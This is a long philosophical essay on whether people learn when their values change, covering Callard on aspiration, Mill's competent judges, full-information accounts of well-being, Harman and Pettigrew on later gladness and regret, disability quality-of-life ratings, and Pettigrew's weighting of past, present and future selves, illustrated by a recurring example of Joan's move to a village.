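Callard thinks that coming to care about something can be learning, even though caring is more than believing. She calls this process aspiration. When she began a doctorate in classics in her early twenties, she had only a vague idea that it would help her live a fulfilling life. She was trying to come to like the subject, rather than sampling it to see whether she did. She worked through thousands of pages of translation and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin, and she gradually began to see what was good about the work.

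Giving up vegetarianism was different. While visiting relatives in Hungary, Callard decided that a good guest wouldn't keep refusing the food, so she set out to enjoy meat, which she calls self-cultivation. She already valued hospitality, so she could see in advance exactly what she stood to gain, and that value didn't change.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, considers an argument, adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson, that nothing like aspiration is possible. If a person's new value follows from values they already have, they have only worked out what they were committed to. If it doesn't follow, it came to them by accident or from outside, and they didn't bring it about. Callard replies that a person can have an inkling of a value. Aspirants act on that inkling to grasp the value better, and they measure themselves against the person they are trying to become.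 She calls this "agent-driven learning in the domain of value". A music student goes to a concert because of her present, partial grasp of music, not because her later self somehow causes her to go, but she would need the fuller grasp she may have later to say what was good about going.

Callard says that aspirants act on proleptic reasons, which she introduced in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016). Katsafanas's *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2019) retells her main example. A student in a music class listens to a symphony to get a good grade, but she would refuse any way of getting the grade that didn't also help her appreciate music. She has to promise herself chocolate to keep listening, which a music lover wouldn't need to do. One side of her reason, the grade, appeals to her now, but she will see the other side properly only if she comes to love music.

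The student listens to music in order to care about music, so her listening is already part of the change. Someone who takes a drug to reduce a craving for cigarettes is different. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that the drug-taker changes their desires for the sake of something they already want, and that the change merely happens to them.

If Callard is right, people can rationally begin some transformative experiences before they know what these will be like. An inkling can also guide a choice between two such experiences, because it is an inkling of something specific, such as music or classics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of Callard's objections to L. A. Paul's appeal to discovery is that it can't guide such a choice. Callard also denies that people become parents in a single leap. According to Thomason's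 *Aspiration*, Callard thinks they fantasise about having children and watch other people's, in fits and starts, and say "let's go for it" partway through a longer process.

Aspirants can also predict how their values will change. Bill, another of Callard's examples, has never been a fan of classical music, but he listens to a piece every night before bed and has bought a subscription to the symphony. If all goes well, he will value music more than he does now. An objectivist would tell him to raise his estimate of music's value today, based on what people who love it say. He could do that and still have most of the work of coming to value music ahead of him, because he lacks more than a good opinion of it. This seems the best reason not to treat a predictable change in values as proof that nobody learned anything.

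Ebels-Duggan (2017), in *Beyond Words*, holds that people often come to embrace a value through direct experience of a person or thing, and that in many cases no account of the reasons for it would have let them appreciate it fully. Joan may therefore be unable to explain to her brother what she now sees in the village, even if there is something there to see. She would be just as unable to explain it if there weren't, so her difficulty doesn't show whether she has learned something.

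### Whether aspiration is anything special

Katsafanas doubts that aspirants need a special kind of reason, and gives running as an example. Katsafanas once detested running but wanted to enjoy it, because it was a chance to be outdoors and clear the mind. With practice it stopped being gruelling, which removed a reason against it, and Katsafanas began to notice things to like, such as a sense of control over fatigue. Ordinary reasons explain each run, and the balance between them changed over time. It also isn't unusual to have only a rough idea of what one is aiming for. For example, two friends can deliberately argue about who is at fault without seeing the old resentments behind the argument.

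This seems right about why people keep running, but it complicates the claim that they are learning. Finding out that one enjoys mastering one's fatigue is a discovery, but getting fitter isn't, since it makes running less unpleasant only by changing the runner's body. People who come to love music probably go through something similar. They start to hear patterns that were there all along, and they also grow fond of what they have heard often. Callard calls the whole process learning, but the growing fondness may be only a change of taste.

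In the 2017 essay, Callard also says that she is treating all the changes she discusses as changes for the better. The student can learn to appreciate music only if there is something good about it. Someone who spent years learning to appreciate something worthless, with teachers urging them on, might also look back and say that this was what they had been after all along. Whether such approval is evidence depends on whether people who have had an experience are better judges of it.

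Still, Callard needs far fewer facts about value than an objectivist does. Music has to be worth appreciating, but there doesn't have to be a fact about how much better it is than hiking. The drawback is that aspiration explains how people learn to see that a thing is good, but not how they learn to rank it. Joan may have learned to see what is good about living among people who know her business, but she wouldn't learn from that alone to rank the village above the city. Franklin may understand education better when he retires, but he could still put health first.

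### Changes nobody was looking for

Many people come to new values without trying to. Saul was travelling to Damascus to take followers of Jesus prisoner when, according to the Book of Acts, a light flashed around him and a voice asked why he was persecuting Jesus. He was soon preaching in Jesus's name. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* (Faulkner, 2019) treats this as the prototype of a conversion. Saul didn't choose it and couldn't have reasoned his way to it from his old beliefs. Afterwards he no longer had any of the concerns that had sent him to Damascus. Faulkner concludes that conversion is the opposite of rational deliberation.

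Callard accepts that an accident can start a change of values, and that in some cases it explains the whole change. Someone who happens to be in Osaka, with its exceptional food, may first become interested in food there. But Callard thinks such an interest seldom becomes a passion without years of work. Victoria Paul takes up Callard's distinction between transformative revelations and transformative activities, and suggests that illness, though nobody seeks it, can involve such activities.

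An unsought change could still be learning. People find out that it is raining by getting wet, and if Saul did see the truth, it hardly matters that he wasn't looking for it. But it is hard to tell whether he did. Converts usually have a story about their past in which, as Faulkner describes it, they attribute a massive error to the old self and explain how the error ended. Saul's could be that sin had blinded him. Faulkner argues that such a story isn't enough, because to make proper sense of the old outlook, the convert needs some norm or value that both selves accept.

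Scientists have something like this after a revolution, because the new theory lets them explain why the old one worked as well as it did. In an example Faulkner takes from Michael Lynch, Abel and Cain have nothing like this. Abel believes the Earth is 7,000 years old because he takes the Bible to be the most reliable source on the question. Cain relies on the fossil record and believes the Earth is much older. Each can defend his method only by relying on it. If Abel used to think as Cain does, he can't show his former self that he has learned anything.

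Joan's brother could look for common ground of this sort in her letter. Suppose she writes that she used to find her neighbours nosy and now sees that they are kind. He can ask what they did. If one of them drove her to hospital at three in the morning, the old Joan would have called that kind too. If she can tell him only that the city had made her shallow, he has no more reason to believe the new Joan than the old one.

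## Whether the person who has had the experience judges better

Suppose Joan had never lived outside the city before her employer sent her away. She can tell her brother that she has now tried both lives, and that she had tried only one when she told him to keep the flat. People often argue this way. Somebody who has eaten both durian and pineapple seems better able to rank them than somebody who has eaten only pineapple, and parents sometimes make the same argument to friends who have no children.

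### The preference of those who know both

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to prefer it. Philosophers call these people competent judges. Mill used this test to rank the pleasures of the mind above those of the body. He thought that if a pig or a fool disagreed, it was because they knew only their own side of the question.

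Joan's letter wouldn't pass Mill's test by itself, because it expresses one person's preference and the test requires the same preference from nearly everyone who has tried both ways of living. Her brother would also have to hear from people who spent a year in a village and went straight back. He won't find them by asking around the village, because the newcomers who remain are mostly people whom village life suited or changed.

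Later philosophers replaced Mill's experienced judges with an imaginary, fully informed one. On a full-information account, a person's good is what they would want for its own sake if they fully understood the lives open to them, including what each would be like to live. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces the idea from Mill through Henry Sidgwick to Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and others. Sidgwick thought that anyone who defines the good by desire should consider what a person would desire given a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting the desired thing would be like.

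Supporters of these accounts say that an informed desire for something *makes* it good for the person, whereas objectivists think a desire can be mistaken about how good something is. The philosopher David Enoch asks why, if the supporters are right, they require the desire to be informed. People clean a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right and cleaning it would be pointless.

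Sobel replies with the example of a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the taster's palate between flavours and vary the order, so that the taster reacts to the ice cream and not to, say, toothpaste. They can do this without any view about which flavour the taster ought to like. Information matters because it similarly makes a desire a response to the thing as it is. A woman who longs to marry her school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, in a sense wants a marriage that isn't available.

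On this view, Joan's new preference has authority to the extent that it responds to what the village and the city are really like. But her year may have both informed her judgment and distorted it.

### An adviser who has lived every life

If some knowledge comes only from experience, Joan would be fully informed only if she had lived every life she might lead. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in work from the following year, argue that this is a serious problem for such accounts.

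Sobel gives the example of first kisses. A perfectly informed adviser would need to know what each of a person's possible first kisses would be like, but after trying one, the adviser could no longer experience the others as someone who had never kissed anybody. Longer stretches of life raise the same problem. An adviser who tried forty years in the city and then forty in the village would arrive in the village used to decades of city life, which Joan would not be if she moved now.

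The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. A post on the forum LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author sets out Sobel's objections to this amnesia model. Suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, so the adviser may be unable to judge it fairly. The process might also drive the adviser insane. An adviser who stayed sane might be so used to perfection that an ordinary life seemed like life after severe brain damage, and might conclude that the person would be better off dead.

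Even without amnesia, a person would have more than one possible adviser. Outlooks change over time, so Joan fully informed at thirty may disagree with Joan fully informed at sixty. Picking one of them looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires some way to weigh their preferences against each other.

Rosati doubts that one adviser could appreciate every life. Norlin's 1995 review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* explains the argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Unlike choosing a flavour of ice cream, which leaves a person's tastes unchanged, choosing between these lives means cultivating certain sensibilities or suppressing them. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have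 to change so completely from one to the other that they would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

Rosati also asks why anyone should care what such an adviser wants. Suppose someone freely points out their friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts the friends, the adviser must feel for them, and may then want the person to be gentler. If the person has no such sympathy, the advice may not move them, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie merely because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would want it.

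### Less perfect advisers

Railton's version already answers part of this, because it relies on what an informed self would want the *uninformed* self to want. A fully informed person doesn't need a cinema listing to know when a film starts, but they could still advise someone who doesn't know to look it up. Similarly, an adviser who loves chocolate could tell the chocolate-hater to order something else.

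This helps less with the tactless friend, because the adviser's sympathy affects the advice. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu argues against Rosati that a person's ideals can be part of what motivates them now. If the tactless friend already admires gentle people, the adviser's recommendation appeals to something they care about. If they don't, Rosati's objection still stands.

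None of this explains how the adviser could know what all those lives are like, so other replies require the adviser to know less. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if "full" information means everything there is to know about the options. They don't count against an account based on what a person would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing.

*Against utilitarianism*, a survey of this debate by the writer gwern, describes two further replies. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as people do when they rank ice creams. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser could assess a life from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. Tupa's approach would work for the funfair closet, but less well for a life that people disagree about after living it.

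crazy88 and the co-author prefer a parliament. Its members are versions of the person who have developed from different starting points and along different paths, and they vote and make trades with one another. Each has lived only one life, so nobody needs amnesia. But no member can compare their own life with all the others, and the choice of members matters. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, a parliament picked at random would have a mad majority. The post therefore offers the parliament as a way of finding out roughly what someone values, and doesn't claim that its votes define what is good for them.

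Joan's brother needs only a rough guide. He has heard from two members of such a parliament, the Joan who left and the Joan who wrote the letter. He would also like to hear from the Joan who would have stayed in the city that year. The village would not have changed her tastes, and she might have been just as pleased with her choice.

### Being glad afterwards

"I'm glad I went" is probably the most natural way for the later Joan to defend her decision. People also make decisions based on whether they expect to be glad afterwards. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) gives the example of choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works tonight, and concludes that she should work. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to what would otherwise have happened, whatever one's mood.

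A fourteen-year-old considering a baby could reason the same way. If she conceives now, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. Harman thinks she should still wait, because her life would go much better if she became a mother later. But if she has the baby now, she could later admit that waiting would have been better and still reasonably prefer the world that has her child in it.

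Harman uses the case to reject a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Suppose a person reasonably believes that she will later have a reasonable preference, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge their value. According to the principle, she should adopt that preference now. Harman thinks the principle's similarity to the Reflection Principle for credences is misleading. Beliefs always aim at the same truth, but reasonable preferences depend partly on whom a person loves, which changes over time. The mother's preference is reasonable because she loves her child. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she doesn't have that basis for preferring to conceive.

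If the girl waits until her twenties and has Tommy, she will be glad she waited. That she would be glad either way doesn't fully explain why her reasoning fails, because people usually take this to mean that they can't go wrong, and Harman thinks this girl can. Comparing how glad she would be after each choice doesn't show which is better either. Harman imagines Mary, a mother of four who is barely managing and knows that a fifth child would leave them all considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad that she was prudent. Mary would be gladder after the worse choice, because love for a child is more intense than satisfaction at having been prudent.

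Harman still thinks that later gladness is usually evidence that a choice is right. For example, she will be glad she worked on the paper because working on it is better. Gladness is not good evidence if it is unreasonable or rests on misleading information. Nor is it good evidence if it comes from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

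That last exception could undermine Joan's judgment of the move. Harman applies it to someone who thinks of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime and expects to come out tougher, more respectful of authority and pleased about both. She thinks it would be bad reasoning to join because of that future approval. If Joan is glad about the village because she can no longer see herself as the woman who worked late and loved it, her gladness is little evidence for her brother about whether the move was a good idea. It is better evidence if she is glad because she sleeps better, which she wanted before she left.

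### Deborah's two possible children

Pettigrew discusses a similar case with a more clear-cut choice. Deborah has decided to have a baby and could try now or in three months. She has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. The virus will be gone in three months. She would much rather have a child without that prognosis, but if she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she wouldn't swap them for any other, including the different child she would have had by waiting.

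Pettigrew and Harman agree that Deborah should wait. Pettigrew argues that a choice should take account of the utilities a person has now as well as those they will have later. Deborah will value the result equally highly whichever child she has. Her later utilities therefore don't favor either option, so her present preference for a child without the prognosis decides between them.

He also thinks that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning compares the wrong things, which he illustrates with two menus. One consists of pill A followed by lemon sorbet, and the other of pill B followed by dark chocolate ice cream. Pill A makes the diner love both desserts, and pill B makes the diner hate both. Either way, they will like the chocolate somewhat better than the lemon. With invented utilities, the case looks like this:

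| | Lemon sorbet | Dark chocolate ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| After pill A | 8 | 10 |
| After pill B | −8 | −7 |

A diner who picks the first menu gets a dessert worth 8 to them but wishes it were the chocolate, while a diner who picks the second gets one worth −7 and is glad it isn't the lemon. The first menu is better, even though only the second leaves the diner glad about their dessert. The useful comparison is how much a person would value what they got from each option.

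The same thing could happen to Joan. On the value-change reading, she valued the city at 5 when she left and now values the village at 9, so she gained by moving if the two numbers are on the same scale. But suppose the year had spoiled the city for her, so that she now valued the city at 1 and the village at 4. She would still be glad she had moved, and could sincerely say so, though her life would be worth 4 to her when it could have been worth 5.

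Regret is no more reliable. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, could write the novel she has been planning for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think the book a failure and regret writing it. If she never writes it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. Pettigrew doesn't think this makes her choice especially puzzling, because either way she would be comparing what she has with a world she won't be living in.

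He concludes that the reasoning is always deeply mistaken, even when someone is only deciding whether to go for a run or watch a film. That goes further than Harman, who treats gladness as a clue to which option is better. Gladness can be a good clue when a person's values don't change, since someone who watched the film but would rather have gone for a run can compare the two on a single scale. If Joan's values have changed, a friend who wants to know whether she chose well would learn more by asking how her life is going than whether she is glad she moved.

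### How people rate life with an illness or disability

People who are seriously ill or disabled often rate their lives higher than others expect. In *Whose Quality of Life?* (2003), Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson discuss ratings on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. Members of the public rated life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. People without a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, rated life with one at 0.80, while people who had one rated it at 0.92. In *The Disability Paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger reported that 54.3% of their interviewees with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent.

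Suppose a keen hill walker loses the use of his legs. He had expected life in a wheelchair to be worth 0.5, but three years later he rates it at 0.8. He may have known too little when he made the first estimate, because he pictured the hills he couldn't climb and forgot the meals, work and friends that take up most of the week. In that case the first estimate was a mistake, and the later one deserves more trust.

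He may instead have adapted. The first year could have been as bad as he feared, before he got quick at managing the chair and stopped noticing the stares. His forecast would then have been right about the first year and wrong about the rest. He could adapt without any change in what he cares about, and someone who knew enough about adaptation could have told him to expect it.

Or his values may have changed. Perhaps he has joined a choir and now cares about singing as he once cared about the hills. His old estimate could then have been accurate by his old values, and losing those values wouldn't in itself have made him better informed about them.

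As with Joan's choice, a single rating can't separate these explanations. Asking him at several points over the three years would help to detect adaptation. It would also help to ask how he now rates a life spent walking in the hills. If he still rates it as highly as before, that is evidence against his having stopped caring about it. Patients and outsiders may also use the scale differently, since someone who has spent a month in intensive care may mean something else by 0.8.

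Researchers often obtain such ratings by asking how many years of full health a person would accept instead of ten years with the condition. A rating of 0.56 then means a patient would accept 5.6 years, giving up nearly half the time to be well. A patient can therefore think that outsiders are much too gloomy about dialysis and still want very much to come off it.

Some philosophers explain disabled people's satisfaction as adaptive preference, or sour grapes, in which someone comes to think well of a worse option because they can't escape it. Harman reports that in 2009 Elizabeth Barnes criticised this explanation of deaf people's preference for their own lives. The explanation needs an independent reason to think the option is worse, because otherwise it only restates the outsider's opinion. The fact that someone has come to like the only life they have had isn't such a reason, since the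 same is true of most hearing people and nobody distrusts their judgement for it.

Barnes later drew attention to the ideas available to people as they work out who they are. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the idea of a "brave inspiration" is readily available to disabled people as a way to see themselves, but that of a "thriving person in an unconventional body" is not. If outsiders also lack the second idea, they may underrate a disabled person's life partly because they can't picture it going well.

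Harman also rejects the sour-grapes explanation, but she doesn't conclude that being deaf is as good as hearing. She thinks it can be entirely reasonable for deaf adults and their parents not to wish the deafness had been cured, since it shaped the people they have become and the people they love. Parents deciding about a deaf baby are not yet attached to the adult the baby will become, and she argues that they should choose the cure. This depends on her claim that deafness limits a life in ways its benefits don't make up for, which she admits is controversial. Pettigrew disagrees with her analysis of the disability rights literature. Harman's point about attachment also applies to hearing adults, who are attached to lives that hearing has shaped, so their being glad they can hear doesn't settle what is best for a baby either.

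Mill's test gives special weight to the judgment of people who become disabled as adults, because they have lived both with and without a disability. People who have recovered from a condition have also lived both ways, but they don't always agree with current patients. In *Misremembering Colostomies?*, Smith and colleagues (2006) found that former colostomy patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did, though both groups had lived with and without one. Former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or current patients may have persuaded themselves that their lives were better than they were. Or each group may have reported accurately by the values it held at the time.

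### What the later self may have forgotten

The comparison with ice cream assumes that a person can taste the second flavour and still remember the first. Olivia Bailey (2023) argues in *What Must Be Lost* that some transformations put this kind of memory at risk. She is concerned with changes in sensibility, roughly a person's emotional orientation to the world, which affects how good, dull or alarming things seem to them. Someone whose sensibility changes may no longer know what life was like under the old one, and may also be unable to make sense of what they used to feel.

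Suppose Joan used to walk home through the city at midnight, delighted that everything was still open. She remembers the route and that she was delighted. But when she pictures the walk now, she may imagine the noise and litter as she would experience them today, and wonder how she could have enjoyed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of adults who marvel that they ever believed in Santa Claus. They know they did, but can't get back into that frame of mind.

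If that has happened to Joan, she is no longer a competent judge of the two lives, even though she has lived both. She knows the village firsthand, but her new sensibility has coloured her memory of the city. Her earlier self knew the city firsthand and had only heard about the village from other people. The later Joan probably still has the advantage, since a faded memory of ten years in a place contains more information than a cousin's letters. But her advantage is smaller than it seemed when she said she had tried both, and it could shrink further the longer she stays.

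Mill had similarly noticed that many people start out with a taste for higher pleasures and later sink into idleness, which seems to count against his ranking because these people have known both. He replied that the capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant" and that these people had lost it before they gave up the higher pleasures. He doubted that anyone who remained equally able to enjoy both kinds had ever calmly preferred the lower. His reply makes the test more demanding, because a judge must still be able to enjoy both things, but also easier to abuse. A villager can dismiss people who go back to the city by saying they have lost their feeling for quiet, and a city-dweller can make the same kind of claim about people who stay in the village.

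Joan's brother could at least invite her to spend a fortnight in the flat before he gives it up. If she enjoys the midnight walk as much as before and still wants to go back to the village, her preference will be hard to dismiss. If she lies awake listening to the traffic, he will have learned that the city no longer suits her, but he still won't have heard from anyone who can feel the appeal of both lives.

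## Weighing the values of past, present and future selves

Suppose Joan's year in the village changed her values and taught her nothing. Then neither the Joan who left nor the Joan who wrote the letter is mistaken, and nobody can choose between them by asking which is better informed. If Joan saw the change coming, she had the same problem before she left. She had to choose one life for two sets of values, and expected utility theory works with one set at a time. (Objectivists would deny that her values could change unless her beliefs did.)

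### Three simpler answers

She could go by the values she has when she chooses. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, notes that some philosophers accept this as what the standard theory already implies. But it can give odd results. Pettigrew imagines Erik, who can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and get a trip to a white-knuckle theme park if he lives to be ninety. He would love the trip now, so if only his present values count, he should pay, even though he probably won't enjoy it at ninety.

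Erik could reply that he also wants his ninety-year-old self to have a nice time. Isaacs makes the point more generally. As Randell reports it, people can give their future utilities due consideration within their present ones, so they don't need a compromise between selves. This reply works for Erik, but only because he happens to care about his older self. If he despised old people, including the one he will become, his present values would give him no reason to spare his older self the rollercoasters.

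A second answer is that people's values never really change. Someone who prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays wants the same thing all week, which is to enjoy what they eat. If a friend asks them on Monday which to deliver on Friday, they should say chocolate. Pettigrew's brother once said that he didn't want to learn to like broccoli, because then he would end up eating it, and he hated it. The joke is that he would no longer hate broccoli once he had learned to like it.

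It is harder to say what Joan wanted all along. Pettigrew has two objections to the natural answer, that she wanted to get whatever she prefers at the time. First, his character Chinara will long to have written a novel while she is writing it, but will stop caring once it is finished. She would never get what she wants at the time, yet it seems rational for her to write it. Second, the view would require people to give up their values too easily. Joan would have to become anyone who would be slightly more content than she is.

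The third answer appeals to people's preferences about what to prefer. Giang values seriousness and doesn't care for frivolity, but he would like to value frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does. Pettigrew thinks this is a good reason for Giang to spend more time with Gail. This answer doesn't help when people's preferences and their preferences about those preferences change together. Joan may have been proud of her ambition while she had it, and may now be relieved to have lost it. She could ask which of these attitudes she would prefer to have, but that preference might have changed too.

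It also isn't clear why the higher-order preference should take priority. Someone who loves spy novels but wishes they loved Virginia Woolf could bring the two preferences into line by reading more Woolf or by becoming less snobbish about spy novels.

### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew's own answer is the Aggregate Utility Solution. He treats a person as a group whose members are that person's selves at different times. In Pettigrew's account for Cardiff University, the present self makes decisions on the group's behalf for now and will soon hand that power to the next self, much as it received it from the last one. It should therefore choose by an average of what the members want:

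V(a) = Σz Cr(z|a) Σt αt ut(az)

Here *a* is an option and V(a) is its overall value. The person should choose the option with the highest overall value. A state of the world, *z*, includes both how things turn out and what the person values at each time. Cr(z|a) is the person's present credence in *z*, on the supposition that they choose *a*. Each *t* is a time and corresponds to one self. The utility that the self at *t* in state *z* assigns to the outcome of choosing *a* is ut(az). The weight αt is how much that self counts, from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1.

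The inner sum averages the utilities that the different selves assign to a single outcome. The outer sum is an ordinary expected utility over all the ways things might go. Only utilities need averaging, because a person's present credences should already take account of their past beliefs and the beliefs they can foresee having.

Pettigrew defends averaging in particular by arguing that a compromise shouldn't be further from the members' views than it has to be. In his example, three friends are deciding between the cinema and darts. Omar values them at 3 and 6, Pepijn at 8 and 9, and Quentin at 6 and 3. A compromise of 6 and 1 would be silly, because 6 and 4 is closer to each friend's values. If distance means straight-line distance on a graph, then for any compromise that isn't a weighted average, there is another that is closer to everyone's values. But this argument doesn't determine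 how much weight each friend should get.

### Aneri's two job offers

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer and to work for her council as a conservation officer. She currently values conformity only a little more than deciding things for herself. The conservation job leaves some room for her own decisions, while police work leaves very little and would frustrate her. But she knows that people's values tend to shift to suit their jobs. Pettigrew cites research by Bardi and colleagues suggesting that police training causes such a shift, and doesn't just attract people who would have changed anyway.

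Suppose that Aneri now values police work at 3 and conservation work at 7. If she joined the police, she would come to value police work at 8. Conservation work would leave her values as they are. Let α be the weight on her present self, with the rest on one later self:

- Police: 3α + 8(1 − α) = 8 − 5α
- Conservation: 7α + 7(1 − α) = 7

She should join the police only if α is below 0.2. By her present values she would lose 4 by joining, and her later self would be only 1 better off than a later self in conservation. Her later self must therefore count for more than four times as much as her present self.

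Other utilities give very different thresholds. Pettigrew works the example twice with numbers of his own, and Joan's figures fit the same pattern.

| | Changing option, valued now | Other option | Changing option, valued later | Present self's weight must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aneri, as above | 3 | 7 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Aneri, Pettigrew's first version | 3 | 5 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Aneri, Pettigrew's second version | 2 | 6 | 18 | 0.75 |
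| Joan before her move | 2 | 5 | 9 | 0.57 |

In Pettigrew's second version, Aneri also has a past self who agrees with her present self, so the last column for that version shows the two selves' combined weight.

These sums don't include what a contented police officer would think of a life in conservation. The philosopher Krister Bykvist had already argued in *Prudence for changing selves* (2006) that such opinions are irrelevant. He discusses someone who will wish they were single if they marry and wish they were married if they don't. Like Cheragh with her novel, they would regret either choice. Bykvist thinks what counts is how a person feels about a life while leading it.

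Under that test, Aneri compares 8 with 7 and joins the police, and nobody has to set any weights. But the test gives no weight to her present dislike of police work, however strong, even if she stood to gain only a tenth of a point. Bykvist, however, is asking what is prudent, meaning what is best for Aneri herself. She might accept that she would be better off in the police and still, without being irrational, refuse to become someone who likes taking orders.

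Bykvist also sees a difficulty in using preferences as the measure when those preferences depend on the choice. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist worries that incoherence could result if a person's preferences determine what is *better* for them and their desires determine what is *good* for them.

### What past selves are owed

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide what to do partly by what they wanted ten years ago. Derek Parfit had wanted to be a poet when young, and R. M. Hare had wanted to drive trains. Few people would say that either of them should have taken the desire into account after losing it.

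Brandt credits a harder case to Parfit and James Griffin. A lifelong atheist has always prided himself on facing death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If past values count for nothing, he should call one, and many people find that hard to accept. Pettigrew, who calls the man Bill, suspects that his values haven't changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them, as a box of chocolates tempts someone who still cares more about their health. Pettigrew contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. It seems fine for her to call a priest, because her wish for one reflects values she really has. If Pettigrew is right about Bill, a late change of mind may reflect neither learning nor new values.

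In his own argument for giving past selves some weight, Pettigrew compares them to other people whose sacrifices have benefited us. Roshni's grandmother, who has died, gave up painting and country walks to teach her. She wanted Roshni to go to university, but Roshni is leaning slightly against it. Pettigrew thinks Roshni could reasonably let her grandmother's wish tip the balance, and that she even has some obligation to consider it, because she has justly benefited from her grandmother's sacrifices. He applies the same principle to Blandine, the would-be musician who now wants to study physics. She has her university place because her earlier selves stayed in to study while their friends went out.

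He adds a condition to rule out moral blackmail. People who do favours in order to be owed something are making an investment rather than a sacrifice. So under this principle, Roshni owes her grandmother nothing if the teaching was meant to get her to university, but does owe her something if it was meant to make her free to choose.

That condition creates a problem in Blandine's case. Pettigrew suggests imagining that she studied so that she would have a good choice later. But someone who wants above all to be in a band probably practises in order to be in one, and by his own test that is an investment. The principle would then protect the past selves who didn't mind what happened next, but not the ones who cared most.

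Joan's earlier self may have a better claim. If she gave up her weekends for years to save enough to live as she liked, and Joan now lives on those savings in the village, then Joan has some reason, though not necessarily a strong one, to consider what her earlier self wanted done with the flat. On the figures in the table, if Joan still values the city at 5, she should stay in the village unless her earlier self gets more than 57% of the weight.

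### How far away the later self is

Most people care less about what happens to them in thirty years than about what happens tomorrow. The chance of dying first explains only a little of this. For that risk alone to explain why someone would rather have one block of chocolate today than two next week, they would have to think they were as likely as not to die before then.

Parfit argued instead that it can be reasonable to care more about the selves one is more closely connected to, and a person shares more memories, beliefs and hopes with tomorrow's self than with the self of thirty years from now. Pettigrew uses this idea to weight the values of different selves. If Aneri gives each year's self less weight than the one before, her choice depends on how much less. Suppose she has forty years ahead of her and would take on police values within a year. If the weight falls by 10% each year,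 her present self gets about a tenth of the total, and she should join the police. If it falls by 30%, her present self gets about three-tenths, and she should take the conservation job.

Weights of this kind change over time, and the person's preferences may change with them. Joan might pay to renew the lease on her flat in January and pay a penalty to end it in June. Economists call such a person exploitable, because someone could profit from the switch. In Pettigrew's example, a person prefers tickets for *Hamilton* in the morning and for *In the Heights* in the afternoon. They pay for *Hamilton*, then pay again to swap, and end up with tickets they could have had for nothing. Arif Ahmed argues that Parfit's reason for discounting leads to preferences like these and is therefore irrational.

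Pettigrew accepts that people who discount in this way can lose money but denies that this makes them irrational, since they might never meet anyone who offers them those two deals in that order. Fixed preferences wouldn't always serve them better either. If they had wanted *In the Heights* all day and could choose only once, in the morning, they would have picked the wrong show by the standards they actually held that morning. This seems right, though Joan would still be wise to look for a lease she can end cheaply.

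### How different the later self's values are

Weighting every self equally would keep a person's preferences from switching, but it has the worse problem that it can favor adapting to oppression over resisting it. Suppose someone's past and present selves value life under an oppressive government at 2. They could campaign for reforms that would raise this to 4 for their past, present and future selves, or they could learn to love the regime, which would raise it to 9 for their future self alone. With equal weights, campaigning averages 4 and giving in averages about 4.3. Pettigrew finds this conclusion monstrous. Even in milder cases, people who trade their values for ones that are easier to satisfy seem to have sold out.

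His remedy is to give a later self less weight the more its values differ from the present self's, at least on the matters at stake in the decision. He doesn't claim that rationality requires this. He thinks people have a good deal of freedom to set the weights, and he offers considerations to help them do it.

Pettigrew's proposal helps with Fernando, who wants to bind himself to giving a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that he will later want the money back. If his retired self had a fixed weight, a strong enough desire for the money would always decide the matter. Under the proposal, the retired Fernando gets less weight the more intensely he disagrees with the present Fernando. The weight must fall at least as fast as the intensity rises, or a strong enough desire for the money would still prevail.

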